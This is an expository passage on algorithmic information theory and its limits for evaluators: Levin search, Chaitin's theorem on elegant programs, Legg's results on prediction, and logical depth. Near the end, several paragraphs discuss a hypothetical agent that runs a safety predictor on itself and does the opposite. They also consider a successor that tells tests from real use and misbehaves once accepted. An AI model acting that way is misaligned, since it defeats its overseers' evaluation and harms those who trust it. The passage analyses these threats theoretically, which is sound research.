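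The rule of natural selection is short, but calling selection a small evaluator would be misleading, because organisms are tested by whether they survive and reproduce in an actual environment, with its weather, predators and parasites. Peck (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, points out that selection makes organisms correlate with their surroundings, so we can learn about an environment by examining what lives there. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, goes further and proposes the principle that organisms cannot be more complex than the environment that selects them. Random mutations alone can raise Kolmogorov complexity, so the principle can't be about that measure. As a claim about adaptation, it fits the count above, in which mutation supplies the raw bits and the environment determines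 which of them survive.

### Levin's universal search

Natural selection needs partly working designs before it can find ones that work well. A short program can find a complete solution even if its evaluator recognizes nothing less, provided that checking is quick. The mathematician Leonid Levin stated this in 1973 in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, where a search problem consists of finding, for a given x, some y of comparable length that passes a fast test. He announced that every such problem has an algorithm whose running time is the best possible, up to a constant factor and a comparatively small added term.

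The idea is to run all programs at once and give the shorter ones more time. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) sets out a version for an ordinary computer, which can run only one program at a time:

1. Set a time budget of t steps, starting with t = 2.
2. Take every program of up to log₂ t bits, shortest first, and run a program of l bits for at most t × 2^(−l) steps.
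3. If a program produces a correct solution, print it and stop.
4. Otherwise double t and go back to step 2.

A one-bit program would get half the budget, and a ten-bit program gets about a thousandth of it. As long as the programs mark their own ends, these shares add up to no more than the whole budget. Suppose that some program of l bits solves the problem in time T, including the time to check its answer. It will have enough time to finish once the budget reaches 2^l × T. Starting again from scratch with each new budget is not very wasteful, because the last pass takes about as long as all the earlier ones together. The whole search therefore takes about

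2^l × T

up to a small factor. Nobody has to know in advance which program is the solver. The search needs little more than an interpreter, a loop and the checker, which discards the wrong answers that nearly all programs give.

The factor 2^l makes the search impractical for all but very short solvers. If the shortest fast solver runs for one second, the search takes about 17 minutes for a solver of 10 bits, 12 days for 20 bits and 34 years for 30 bits. For a solver of 100 bits, about the length of thirteen characters of text, it takes 2^100 seconds, or about 4 × 10^22 years, which is nearly three trillion times the age of the universe.

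Hutter's algorithm removes this factor and also works for problems whose answers are slow to check. It spends a tenth of its time listing proofs to find programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time, another tenth working out which of those programs is fastest for the case in hand, and the rest running the best one found so far. For large enough problems, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof, if that program's time limit is quick to compute. But first it has to find the proof, and the time this takes doubles with every extra bit of the proof's length. For a proof of only 100 bits, Hutter's formula gives around 10^32 steps, before multiplying by the time needed to check each candidate. Hutter calls his constants "tremendous", though he notes that people have applied Levin search successfully when they handled it with care.

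One way to shorten the search is to give the solver a shorter description. The length l depends on the language in which the search writes its programs, and a system that has solved similar problems can reuse parts of the old solutions as single words. If experience shortens the description of a 100-bit solver to 30 bits, the search takes 34 years instead of 4 × 10^22, and at 10 bits it takes minutes. Achille and Soatto make this precise for AI agents that can check their answers. Such an agent could in principle prove any provable theorem without having studied mathematics, by trying every possible proof, so training can improve only its speed, not the range of problems it can solve. They show that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the amount of information that the training data shares with the solution, so each shared bit can halve the search time.

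They also show that this speed-up can't exceed 2^K, where K is the complexity of the process that produced the data. If that process has a 20-bit description, the search can become at most about a million times faster. A system that searches quickly across many kinds of problem must therefore learn and store a lot, and will probably be long, even though a tiny program could eventually find the same answers. Storing a million more bits takes an eighth of a megabyte, while each bit of the solver that the system still has to guess doubles its search time.

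## What can an evaluator never prove about designs larger than itself?

A short evaluator can read and judge a much longer design, but it can never prove one kind of claim about such designs, however much time it has. The best-known example is the claim that a program is as short as possible.

Chaitin (1997), in *The Limits of Mathematics*, calls a program elegant if no shorter program has the same output. Every output a program can produce has at least one elegant program, so there are infinitely many elegant programs. Chaitin proved that any formal system whose theorems are true can prove only finitely many programs elegant.

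### Chaitin's theorem on elegant programs

Chaitin's proof uses a program in LISP, a language in which every program is an expression and running it gives a value. Suppose that a formal system takes the form of a LISP expression N characters long. It runs forever, and from time to time it outputs an expression that it has proved to be elegant. Chaitin wraps another 410 characters of code around it. The combined program works as follows:

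1. Measure the length of the formal system and add 410. The result, N + 410, is the length of the whole program.
2. Run the formal system for longer and longer periods, and look through the expressions it has proved elegant so far.
3. On finding one longer than N + 410 characters, run it and return its value.

If the program ever completed step 3, N + 410 characters of code would have produced the same value as a longer expression that the formal system had proved elegant, so the system would have proved something false. If the system's theorems are true, then, the search never finds such an expression. For example, a formal system of 10,000 characters cannot prove that any program of more than 10,410 characters is elegant.

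The argument is a version of the Berry paradox. "The smallest number that takes at least a billion words to name" seems to name that number in twelve words. Chaitin had stated the proof in words by 1970, but to run it he had to build his own LISP, with a command that runs an endless program for a limited time and collects its output so far. The constant depends on the language, and was 418 characters in an earlier version of *The Limits of Mathematics* (Chaitin, 1995).

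The same reasoning applies to Kolmogorov complexity. In an earlier version of *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin (1994) shows that if the shortest program that lists a formal system's theorems is N bits long, the system cannot prove that any specific object has a complexity above N + c, where c is 2,359 bits in the language he used. Nearly all million-bit strings have a complexity close to a million bits, but a formal system with an N of ten thousand can't prove this about any of them.

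In *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem*, Coquand (2026) had the AI model Claude write a version of the theorem that the proof assistant Agda could check. The result is a procedure that turns any proof that a number's complexity exceeds the limit into a proof that 0 = 1. Coquand also points out that the search program can be so short because its running time doesn't count towards its length.

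An upper bound on a string's complexity is much easier to prove. If the complexity is at most n bits, some program of at most that length prints the string, and running it proves the bound. A system trying to shorten its own code can therefore verify each saving it finds. But if the code is much longer than the system's axioms and rules, the system can never prove that no further saving is possible.

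### Properties that no simple design has

Chaitin's proof uses little logic. It needs only an evaluator that never accepts wrongly and a loop that searches for something the evaluator accepts. A more general result can therefore be inferred from the proof, though Chaitin does not state it as a theorem.

Suppose that only designs of complexity above n have a certain property, and let E be a sound evaluator for that property. Write a program that goes through all possible designs, runs E on them in parallel so that no single design can hold up the search, and prints the first design that E accepts. The program is just E and a short loop. So if E accepts anything at all, the printed design q satisfies

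n < K(q) ≤ K(E) + c

The left side holds because E is sound, and the right side is the output bound. If the complexity of E is at most n − c, the two sides can't both hold, so E accepts nothing.

A 10,000-bit evaluator can still accept an incompressible design of a billion bits, as in the earlier example, but it must also accept some simple design, which the search would print. When no simple design has the property, a small sound evaluator can't accept any design, even a complex one that has it.

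An elegant program, meaning the shortest one that produces its output, can't be much less complex than it is long. A short program that printed it could also run it, and would then produce the same output with less code. A sound evaluator much simpler than n bits therefore can't certify that any program longer than n bits is elegant. The same limit applies to programs that determine which machines up to size N halt. Any such program has a complexity of about N or more, so a sound evaluator much simpler than that can't certify one. Shane Legg used the same kind of argument about powerful predictors.

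### Why certificates don't help

A stronger system might supply a certificate, meaning extra information that makes a claim quick to check. Certificates are useful for many problems, but they can't get around this limit. Suppose E reads a design together with a certificate and never accepts a pair whose design lacks the property. The search can go through all possible pairs and print the design from the first pair that E accepts. The loop is only slightly longer, and the contradiction is the same. Even if the certificate were a trillion bits long and its author were far more intelligent than the evaluator, a search with unlimited time would still reach it.

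To prove a program elegant, a certificate has to show that no shorter program produces the same output. If a shorter program halts, the certificate can include a record of its run, which shows that its output is different. If it runs forever, the certificate has to prove that it does, and for some programs no such proof follows from the evaluator's axioms. The certificate could include its own axioms, but an evaluator that accepted axioms from anyone would also accept false ones and would no longer be sound.

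Observation can establish facts that a certificate can't. In the earlier example, someone recorded a million coin flips in a closed room. Only designs of about a million bits or more can contain the true record, so a small evaluator outside the room can't certify that any design contains it. If the evaluator can look into the room, it can compare the design with the record. The search can't imitate this by trying every possible record, because the evaluator relies on the actual one, which has in effect become part of the evaluator.

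### Which properties a small evaluator can certify

The limit depends on the simplest design that has the property, not on the size of the design under evaluation. A correct sorting program can be only a few lines long, so the limit doesn't prevent a small proof checker from certifying a billion-bit sorting program, given a proof. The same is true of never opening a network connection, since a program that does nothing has that property, and of playing perfect chess, although checking a proof of that might take far too long. Some correct programs have no proof of correctness in a given formal system, and Rice's theorem rules out an evaluator that settles every case, but those limits apply to evaluators of every size.

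Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, combines an AI system's input, its output and a safety policy into one string x. Hasan proves that, for large enough n, a sound formal system can't prove that x both complies with the policy and has a complexity above n, and concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every complex case that complies.

That doesn't follow, because the part about complexity is enough on its own to make the combined statement unprovable. Suppose the policy forbids a car from setting its target speed above 50 km/h. The input x may include a noisy camera image, which makes it extremely complex, but a single comparison is enough to check compliance in every case. Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. This could save the verifier a lot of work, but it would not make the combined statement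 provable, and his theorem gives no reason to think that checking compliance alone requires such a proof.

### What it costs to get past the limit

An evaluator can adopt new axioms, which raises the limit but doesn't remove it. Chaitin argues that mathematicians should be more willing to add axioms, as physicists adopt a new law because it explains a lot. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had extensive numerical support but no proof when he wrote. Because of Löb's theorem, an evaluator can't justify new axioms by first proving that its own proofs are trustworthy.

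A single well-chosen axiom can greatly extend what a theory can prove about complexity. In *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity*, Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues (2013) take the first n-bit string, in alphabetical order, with complexity at least n. They add to Peano arithmetic the axiom that this string's complexity is at least n. One can then run all programs shorter than n bits until they have printed every n-bit string that comes earlier in the order. The paper shows that any program a little shorter than n bits that is still running at that point will run forever. The extended theory can therefore prove the exact complexity of every string whose complexity is up to about n, but not of any string whose complexity is more than a constant above n.

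The difficulty is knowing that the axiom is true. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a similar case, the halting probability Ω, which is the probability that a universal machine halts if coin tosses supply the bits of its program. The first 10,000 bits of Ω would be enough to determine whether each program shorter than 10,000 bits halts.

Suppose a stronger system provides 10,000 bits and claims they are the start of Ω. The evaluator can run all programs in parallel and add up the probabilities of those that have halted. This growing total will eventually disprove a value that is too low. It will never reach a value that is too high, but the evaluator can't distinguish this from a total that hasn't reached the value yet.

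Levin argues in *Forbidden Information* that no method of any kind can create significant information about a specific mathematical sequence, although strings of any complexity are easy to generate. This opposes Gödel's belief that informal arguments could answer any mathematical question. Levin's argument relies partly on an assumption about what physical processes can do, so it is weaker than Chaitin's theorem, but it makes it harder to see where an evaluator would get such axioms.

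Another option is to accept evidence short of proof. Shen (2011), in *Are Random Axioms Useful?*, considers tossing a coin n times and adopting the axiom that the resulting string has a complexity of at least n − 1,000. The chance that this axiom is false is less than 2^(−1000), and if n is large, the formal system could not have proved it. But this assurance comes from the coin tosses, so an evaluator who is given a string by someone who merely claims to have tossed a coin doesn't have it.

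These axioms also don't help settle a question chosen in advance. Suppose that more than a 2^(−1000) share of the possible strings would each give an axiom from which statement F follows. The formal system can already prove that a smaller share of strings violate their axioms. So at least one of the helpful axioms must be true, and F follows without any coin tosses. However, Bienvenu and colleagues show that random axioms make some proofs much shorter unless two well-known classes of problems, NP and PSPACE, are the same.

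The last option is to give up soundness. An evaluator might certify a long string as incompressible whenever gzip fails to shorten it. It would be right about nearly every record of coin flips, but it would also wrongly certify the digits of pi. The inequality above shows that such mistakes are unavoidable. If an evaluator's complexity is below n − c and it accepts some designs, the first design the search prints is too simple to have the property, so accepting it is a mistake. An evaluator can therefore have a tiny error rate on random designs and still be wrong about the first design that a simple search finds.

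### Do axioms have a weight?

Chaitin wanted to draw a broader lesson from his theorem, that nobody can derive a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (Salehi, 2023) traces the objections to this idea. In 1996, for example, Don Fallis argued that any formal system proves infinitely many theorems but only finitely many strings are simpler than the system, so nearly all of its theorems are more complex than its axioms. Chaitin had already narrowed his claim in 1992. He now said that axioms of complexity N can't yield a theorem *asserting* that a specific object is much more complex than N, which Salehi points out is just the original theorem.

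Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, traces the mistake to confusing a sentence with what it is about. The word "Boston" has six letters, even though the city has hundreds of thousands of inhabitants. Similarly, a very short sentence can attribute enormous complexity to something.

In *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, Calude and Jürgensen tried to rescue the principle by subtracting a sentence's length from its complexity. Salehi gives a counterexample. If a sentence S scores at least a little above this measure's limit for provable sentences, then "if a contradiction is true, then S" should also be unprovable, because it is only a few symbols longer and scores nearly the same. But it is a logical truth, so every theory proves it. In *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, Porter (2021) also tried to vindicate Chaitin, using the results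 of Bienvenu and colleagues, but according to Salehi he got a much weaker principle.

Raatikainen also objects to using the limit as a measure of a theory's strength. The exact limit depends on the smallest program that runs forever without the theory being able to prove it, since the theory cannot prove that this program won't print the string in question. Raatikainen can make the limit zero, or far larger than the complexity of the axioms, by changing how the programs are numbered. The theorem still holds because its constant changes too, and the change is usually modest between ordinary programming languages.

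Even with a fixed numbering, a theory with a higher limit is not necessarily stronger. Raatikainen starts with a very weak theory of arithmetic and adds a finite list of true statements that particular programs never halt. With the right list, the extended theory has a higher limit than second-order arithmetic, which is strong enough for all ordinary mathematics, even though the extended theory proves hardly any mathematics.

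N + c is only an upper bound on what a formal system can certify, and the true limit may be much lower. Raatikainen's simplest example is a theory whose axioms are a huge and complicated collection of equations of the form n = n. An evaluator that added all of them to its own axioms would become far more complex but couldn't certify any new designs.

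## Must a predictor be as complex as what it predicts?

An evaluator that can't prove anything useful about a design might still predict what the design will do. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg asked how complex a program must be to predict well. One of the paper's theorems sounds like proof that only a complex system can predict complex things, and people cite the paper for that claim. A less famous result in the same paper makes the theorem matter much less in practice.

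### Learning to predict a sequence

Legg considers endless sequences of zeros and ones that some program can write out. The complexity of such a sequence is the length of the shortest program that writes it out forever. A predictor is a program that reads any finite string of bits and, always after a finite time, outputs a guess for the next bit. A predictor p learns to predict the sequence x₁x₂x₃… if all its guesses are right from some point on. In symbols, there must be a number m such that

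p(x₁…xₙ) = xₙ₊₁ for all n ≥ m

This definition is generous to the predictor, which has unlimited time, memory and data and may make any finite number of mistakes. Nobody needs to be able to tell when it has made its last mistake.

Under this definition, trivial programs can learn extremely complex sequences. For example, a sequence of a billion coin flips followed by zeros forever almost certainly has a complexity close to a billion bits, but a program that always guesses 0 learns it. The program gets about half of the coin flips wrong and makes no mistakes after them.

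In that example the complex part ends before the predictor succeeds, but it doesn't have to. Suppose the same billion flips repeat forever. A short program can look for the shortest repeating pattern that fits the bits so far and guess that it will continue. The program's code stays just as short even once the predictor has a billion bits in memory and is arguably no longer simple, because those bits came from observation.

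A predictor for a single sequence also never needs to be much more complex than the sequence. It can contain the shortest program that generates the sequence, count the bits it has seen, and run the program far enough to output the next one.

### Inverting the guesses

No program can learn every computable sequence. For any predictor p, Legg defines a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of p's guess:

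x₁ = 1 − p(empty string), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), …

The predictor p gets every bit of this sequence wrong. Yet the sequence is about as simple as p, because a program that writes it out needs only a copy of p and a few instructions to run p and flip each prediction.

Guessing at random doesn't help p much. The other program can estimate the probability of each guess and always write the bit that p is less likely to guess, so p's success rate never rises significantly above one half.

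Zhu and Kinzel had pointed out in *Anti-Predictable Sequences*, eight years before Legg, that such sequences exist for every prediction algorithm. They also found that whenever an algorithm beats chance on one sequence, it does worse than chance by the same margin on another that is no more complicated. A predictor that performs well must therefore rely on an assumption, usually implicit, about which sequences are likely.

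Legg's main theorem takes only one more step. Suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It doesn't learn the sequence ω that inverts its guesses, so ω must have a complexity above n. But ω is hardly more complex than p, so

n < K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c

A predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must itself have a complexity of about a million bits.

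A predictor of about that size is also enough. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that write out endless sequences. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of that length, so h takes about n + 1 bits to store, plus roughly 2 log₂(n + 1) bits to mark where it ends. To guess the next bit after seeing k bits, Legg's predictor does the following:

1. Run all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have each produced k + 1 bits.
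2. Discard every program whose first k bits differ from the observed ones.
3. Take the first remaining program in a fixed order and output its next bit.

Once k is large enough, programs that stop or get stuck don't produce enough bits, so the h programs in step 1 are exactly the ones that write forever. The observations then rule out the wrong ones. For n = 1,000, the whole predictor takes about 1,021 bits plus a constant.

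But someone has to supply h. No program can compute h from n. If one could, a predictor containing it would need to store only n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and the predictor would be far smaller than the theorem allows.

Legg also shows that some sequences can't be learned by any small predictor, even one designed for that sequence. To construct such a sequence, take a program that copies the guess of whichever predictor shorter than n bits has made the fewest mistakes so far, and make each bit the opposite of the program's guess. The copied predictor is then wrong at every step. Since there are only finitely many predictors shorter than n bits, all of them keep making mistakes forever and none learns the sequence. A predictor that does learn it must contain information that nobody could get by watching the sequence, however long they watched.

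### Running time instead of program length

The sequences that require large predictors also take an extremely long time to compute. Legg proves that a single small predictor learns every sequence that some program can write out fast enough for the nth bit to appear within 2^n steps, at least from some n onwards.

After seeing n bits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. It keeps the outputs that match the observed bits and go at least one bit further, and it takes its guess from the first of these in a fixed order. Eventually n exceeds the length of the sequence's own program, and from then on the predictor runs that program too. The wrong programs ahead of it in the order can cause only finitely many mistakes. The predictor's code therefore has a fixed length but can learn sequences of any complexity. The proof also works with any other computable time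 limit that keeps growing, such as 2^(2^n), in place of 2^n.

Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* compares the 2^n limit with Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most 10^120 elementary operations in its history. For n above 400, 2^n is larger than that. A sequence that requires a large predictor must repeatedly exceed the limit, so no physical process could keep generating it. Hibbard concludes that the difficulty "lies entirely" with sequences that require a very large amount of computation, and that Legg's small predictor can in principle learn any sequence our universe can generate.

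The small predictor is useless in practice because it runs about 2^(n+1) programs for 2^(n+1) steps each. By about the 200th bit, a single guess would take as many operations as Lloyd allows for the whole history of the universe. Hibbard leaves open whether a predictor efficient enough to run could also learn everything the universe can generate. Legg had already noted that limiting the time available to generate the sequences, but not the predictor's time, makes learning in his sense trivial, and that limiting both makes the analysis much harder.

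Inversion works for running time as well. Flipping a bit takes almost no time, so a predictor that spends at most a million steps on each guess will fail completely on some sequence that takes barely more than a million steps per bit to generate. The old intuition holds up best here, since a predictor that must handle every sequence up to some level of difficulty needs resources to match. For sequences that could actually occur, though, the resource is computing time, and the predictor's code can be short.

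### Proving that a predictor is powerful

No simple program can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, so Chaitin's proof method applies to this ability. If a formal system could prove, for a very large n, that a particular predictor can learn all these sequences, a short program could search the system's proofs and print a predictor far simpler than Legg's main theorem allows.

So every formal system whose theorems are true has a limit beyond which it can't prove this ability for any predictor, even though infinitely many predictors have it. Legg puts the limit "in the order of 1000" for reasonable choices of formal system and machine, but he doesn't show a calculation.

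Legg concludes that because very general predictors must be complex, and complex theories are hard to analyse, their development must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". He argues that past the limit, no one can discover such predictors mathematically. He extends the conclusion to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will bring rewards. In *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) see "no hope" for an implementable general learning algorithm that could learn any computable data.

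This is true of "any computable data", but that includes sequences no physical process could produce. Proof is still possible for the other sequences. For example, Legg proves in his paper that one small program learns every sequence whose bits appear within the 2^n limit. The additional power that a formal system can't certify is the ability to learn sequences too slow for anyone ever to see many of their bits.

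Experiments couldn't certify that power either. A predictor that has been right for a trillion bits may still be wrong about the next one, and nobody can generate the slowest test sequences. An experiment can show how well a predictor does on the kinds of data people give it, which is usually what they want to know. The result is good evidence about other data of the same kind but weak evidence about a sequence built to defeat the predictor.

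### Predicting an opponent

Philosophers were arguing about inversion long before Legg. In the 1960s Michael Scriven claimed that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle, because someone who wants to avoid prediction can repeat the predictor's calculation and then do something else. Reversing the answer doesn't help the predictor, because the avoider will repeat the reversal too.

Scriven's argument assumes that the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, identified this hidden premise and saw no reason to believe it. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will do, and the avoider what the predictor will conclude, so the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. If only the predictor finishes, the avoider never learns the prediction and can't defy it. If the predictor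 doesn't finish, it can only guess. For every predictor there is some avoider that it can't predict, but it doesn't follow that some avoider can escape every predictor.

Hibbard models prediction as a game between two programs, a predictor and an evader. In each round, both output a bit after seeing each other's earlier bits, and the predictor wins if the bits match. Hibbard proves that, for any computable limit on running time, some predictor eventually wins every round against any evader that keeps within the limit. Likewise, some evader eventually wins every round against any predictor that keeps within it. The winner is the side with enough computing time to simulate all its possible opponents.

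A player that flips a fair coin wins half the rounds against anyone, but a program that only imitates randomness loses to an opponent with enough computing power. Hibbard also ran small experiments in which both players learned from lookup tables, which grew when their owner won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one player gained all the memory and kept it, although frequent random choices could prevent this.

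*Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) discusses Hibbard's later proposal to measure intelligence with a game of this kind. It argues that the proposal's central idea is to rate a player by how fast the running times of the opponents it defeats can grow. The rating doesn't depend on the length of the player's own program.

Brand and Dowe (2016), in *The IMP game*, studied a game in which a pursuer tries to match an evader's bit in each round and neither player has a fixed time limit. If both must use programs that always give an answer, neither has a lasting advantage. If the evader picks its program at random, with whatever probabilities, the pursuer can use a finite list of programs long enough to include the evader's with 99 percent probability. The pursuer plays the bits given by the first program on the list and moves to the next program after each mistake, so if the evader's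 program is on the list, the pursuer eventually matches it in every round. The evader can use the same method with the answers flipped. Every strategy therefore has an almost perfect counter-strategy, and it helps to know how the opponent chooses its program.

If a player may answer 1 by halting and 0 by running forever, the pursuer gains a winning strategy. It can copy the evader's answer by running the evader's program. To give the opposite answer, the evader would need a program that halts exactly when the pursuer's program runs forever, and in general no such program exists.

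### Foreseeing what a successor will do

Legg's lower bound applies to predictors that must learn to predict every sequence up to some complexity from its earlier bits alone. An evaluator has an easier task if it judges only one successor and can read its code. A tiny interpreter can then predict the successor's outputs exactly, however complex the successor is, by running the code on the same inputs. But the evaluator may not have enough time to do this, and it may not know the inputs in advance.

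In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson considers whether predicting an agent may take as much computing power as the agent itself uses. He answers that such arguments don't rule out one agent, Alice, predicting another, Bob. Alice may have more computing power than Bob, and if he is likely to defy her prediction, she can seal it in an envelope until he has acted.

To do the opposite of what is predicted, a system must obtain the prediction or compute it. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) gives the conditions for laboratory experiments. For any predictor with a fixed limit on its running time, one can design an experiment whose outcome the predictor gets wrong, provided the experiment can run the predictor on a description of the experiment and use the answer to set its own controls before it records the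 outcome. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply the same construction to AI agents. For any algorithm that predicts whether agents are safe, one can build an agent that runs the algorithm on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts.

Such an agent would cause harm if the evaluator accepted it and would be harmless if the evaluator rejected it. An evaluator that always reaches a verdict must therefore misjudge it, but rejecting it is a much less serious mistake than accepting it, because the evaluator only turns down a harmless design and remains sound. So inversion doesn't rule out a sound evaluator, provided that it rejects some harmless designs.

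Secrecy protects an evaluator less well than it protects Alice. The evaluator can hide its test questions and random choices, but it can hardly hide an acceptance from the successor it has accepted. A successor in use can infer that the evaluator expected it to behave well, and it can then misbehave without having to compute that prediction itself. The evaluator therefore has to predict what the successor would do after acceptance, perhaps from tests that the successor can distinguish from real use. If the evaluator correctly predicts harm and rejects the design, the successor has no chance to prove it wrong.

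A successor that isn't trying to defy predictions may be easy to predict, at least in the respects that matter. A delivery robot might run on a billion bits of code and still take the same route every morning, which a neighbour could learn in a week. People can also predict that a strong chess program will beat them, even if they can't predict its moves.

Even so, a good record of predictions may be of little use when a single mistake would do great harm. Legg's definition of learning allows any finite number of mistakes, at any time. A prison guard who predicts every evening that a certain prisoner will still be there in the morning may be right for ten years and wrong only on the night of the escape. By Legg's definition, the guard could count as having learned to predict the prisoner perfectly, provided that all later predictions are right.

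## What do logical depth and sophistication measure that program size misses?

A record of n coin flips has about the same Kolmogorov complexity as the table showing which programs shorter than n bits ever halt. The table has about 2^n entries, but a short program can rebuild it from the number of programs that halt, which fits in n bits. It runs all the programs until that many have halted, and the rest must run forever.

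Unlike the coin flips, the table is very useful because it shows which programs halt. It would settle many famous conjectures about whole numbers, since a short program can search for a counterexample to each and halt if it finds one. Logical depth distinguishes the table from the coin flips by computing time, while sophistication distinguishes them by amount of structure.

### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, describes logical depth as the plausible number of computational steps in an object's history. A fossil is deep because it is plausible only as the product of a long evolution. A rock may be just as old, but it is not deep if its history was so uneventful that a computer could reproduce its ageing quickly.

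Antunes and colleagues use a simple version of the definition:

depth_c(x) = min { time(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + c }

The logical depth of a string x is the running time of the fastest program that outputs x and is at most c bits longer than the shortest one, where c is the significance level. If c were zero, the measure would be fragile, because a program one bit longer might run a million times faster. If c were unlimited, no string would be deep, because a program can always contain x and print it.

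A million zeros are shallow because the short program that prints them is also fast. A million coin flips are almost certainly shallow too. Their shortest description is about as long as the flips themselves, so a program that contains the flips and prints them is close to the shortest possible, and it is fast. The second million digits of pi might be deep, because the obvious short program has to compute the first million before it reaches them, but nobody has proved that they are.

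Bennett's own definition considers all programs that produce the object. Suppose a computer receives random bits as its program. An object is t deep with b bits of confidence if runs of at most t steps contribute less than 1/2^b of the total probability of producing it. So the hypothesis that a quick process produced the object is less likely than a fair coin landing tails b times in a row.

The halting table is about as deep as an object of its complexity can be. Rebuilding it from the count means waiting for the slowest program that halts, which takes a busy beaver number of steps. No other short program is much faster, by a variant of Turing's argument. Suppose some program of about n bits prints the table within t steps, and a program slightly shorter than n bits runs for more than t steps before it halts. A new program can use the second one as a clock and list every table that programs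 of about n bits print before the clock halts. It then looks up its own entry in each table. If most of the tables list it as halting, it runs forever, and otherwise it halts. At least half of the tables therefore have the wrong entry for it. Another program can do the same to the remaining tables, and after slightly more than n such programs none is left. But the correct table was on the list, so the supposition is false.

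Bennett also gives a recipe for a string that is provably deep and computable. The recipe simulates every computation of fewer than 2^N steps and prints the first N-bit string that these computations produce with a total probability below 2^(−N/2). Such a string must exist, because there are too many N-bit strings for all of them to have a probability that high. Because the recipe is short, computations without the step limit produce the string with a much higher probability. For N in the thousands, following the recipe would take far more time and memory than any physical computer could have. The string has no known use, so a deep object is not necessarily valuable.

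### Why fast processes can't create depth

A single bacterium placed in a bottle of sterile nutrient solution will soon fill it with descendants. Bennett remarks that the first bacterium seems to add a lot of complexity to the sterile bottle, while all its descendants together add very little more. He wanted a measure of complexity that reflects this, so that complexity can spread quickly but arise only slowly.

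Logical depth obeys a theorem called the slow growth law. According to *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. The law holds only up to a polynomial in the running time and a small change in the confidence, so "fast" and "deep" are slightly approximate here.

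*Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2024) gives a short proof that a fast process can produce a deep string only from one that is already deep. For example, suppose a fast process turns x into y, and y is deep because a slow program of 1,000 bits outputs it but no fast program shorter than 5,000 bits does. Suppose also that the shortest fast program for x has 8,000 bits. We can describe x by computing y with the slow program and then specifying which of the process's possible inputs produced it. Random fast programs output x with a probability of about 2^(−8000). They output inputs that lead to y with a total probability of at most about 2^(−5000), since otherwise y would have a shorter fast program. Picking x out of those inputs therefore takes at most about 3,000 bits. This gives x a slow description of at most about 4,000 bits, half the length of its shortest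 fast one, so x must already have been deep.

Random bits don't help much in producing a deep string, because coin flips are very unlikely to spell one out. For infinite sequences, Bienvenu and Porter prove that even a program with unlimited time and an endless supply of random bits has probability zero of producing a "strongly deep" sequence. A sequence is strongly deep if, under any computable time limit, the shortest descriptions of its opening segments that run within the limit exceed the shortest descriptions overall by more and more bits as the segments get longer.

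This matters for evaluators because of another of their results. Some questions about what programs compute have the answer yes for some programs and no for others, such as whether a program outputs 7 when its input is 3. For any such question, the infinite list of correct answers, one for each program, is strongly deep. A simple procedure can use the list to determine which programs halt, so by the slow growth law the list must be as deep as the halting table. Rice's theorem already rules out a program that computes the list, and the newer result shows that adding random guesses doesn't help.

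Two shallow objects can also be deep when taken together. Take a deep string x and a string r of coin flips of the same length, and let y have a 1 wherever x and r differ and a 0 elsewhere. On its own, y is as random as r, so each is almost certainly shallow. But x can be recovered quickly from r and y together, so the pair is deep. An evaluator that inspected the two halves of such a design separately would see only random bits.

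### Making a deep design and judging one

Under the slow growth law, a builder that starts with a few lines of code, some coin flips and one day of computing time is very unlikely to produce a design that takes a year to compute from a short description. But a builder that already has depth can pass it on, as a bacterium does when it copies its genome. An AI system that took months to train can therefore pass the results of its training to a successor in minutes.

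Like the output bound, the law limits evaluators much less than designers, because evaluators are given the design and a one-bit verdict is never deep. For example, let N be 2^p − 1 for some large p, where N is known not to be prime. Its smallest prime factor has a very short description, "the smallest prime factor of 2^p − 1", but finding it may take centuries. If no other short program is much faster, the factor is deep. Checking that a proposed number divides N takes one division, but showing that no smaller prime divides N could take much longer, so the time needed depends on which property the evaluator has to check.

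If an evaluator must confirm that x is the output of a particular short program and can only do so by rerunning the program, it needs at least as much time as the depth of x. Methods of delegated computation can let a stronger party run the program and prove the result. An evaluator that only needs x to pass some quick test can ignore how x was produced.

Depth is also a poor guide to how capable a design is. It measures the work already stored in the design, not what the design could do with more time. The short chess program that searches every line of play is almost certainly shallow, because it is about as short as possible and another program could just print it. Yet with unlimited time it would play perfectly, and it could write out a dictionary of correct moves that is probably very deep.

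No program can compute depth in every case, either. As Bennett points out, a string that seems random and shallow might be the output of a short, very slow program that nobody has found.

### Depth for limited machines

Bennett's definition compares fast programs with programs that have unlimited time, which no real system has. *Feasible Depth* (Doty and Moser, 2007) instead compares limited machines with slightly less limited ones.

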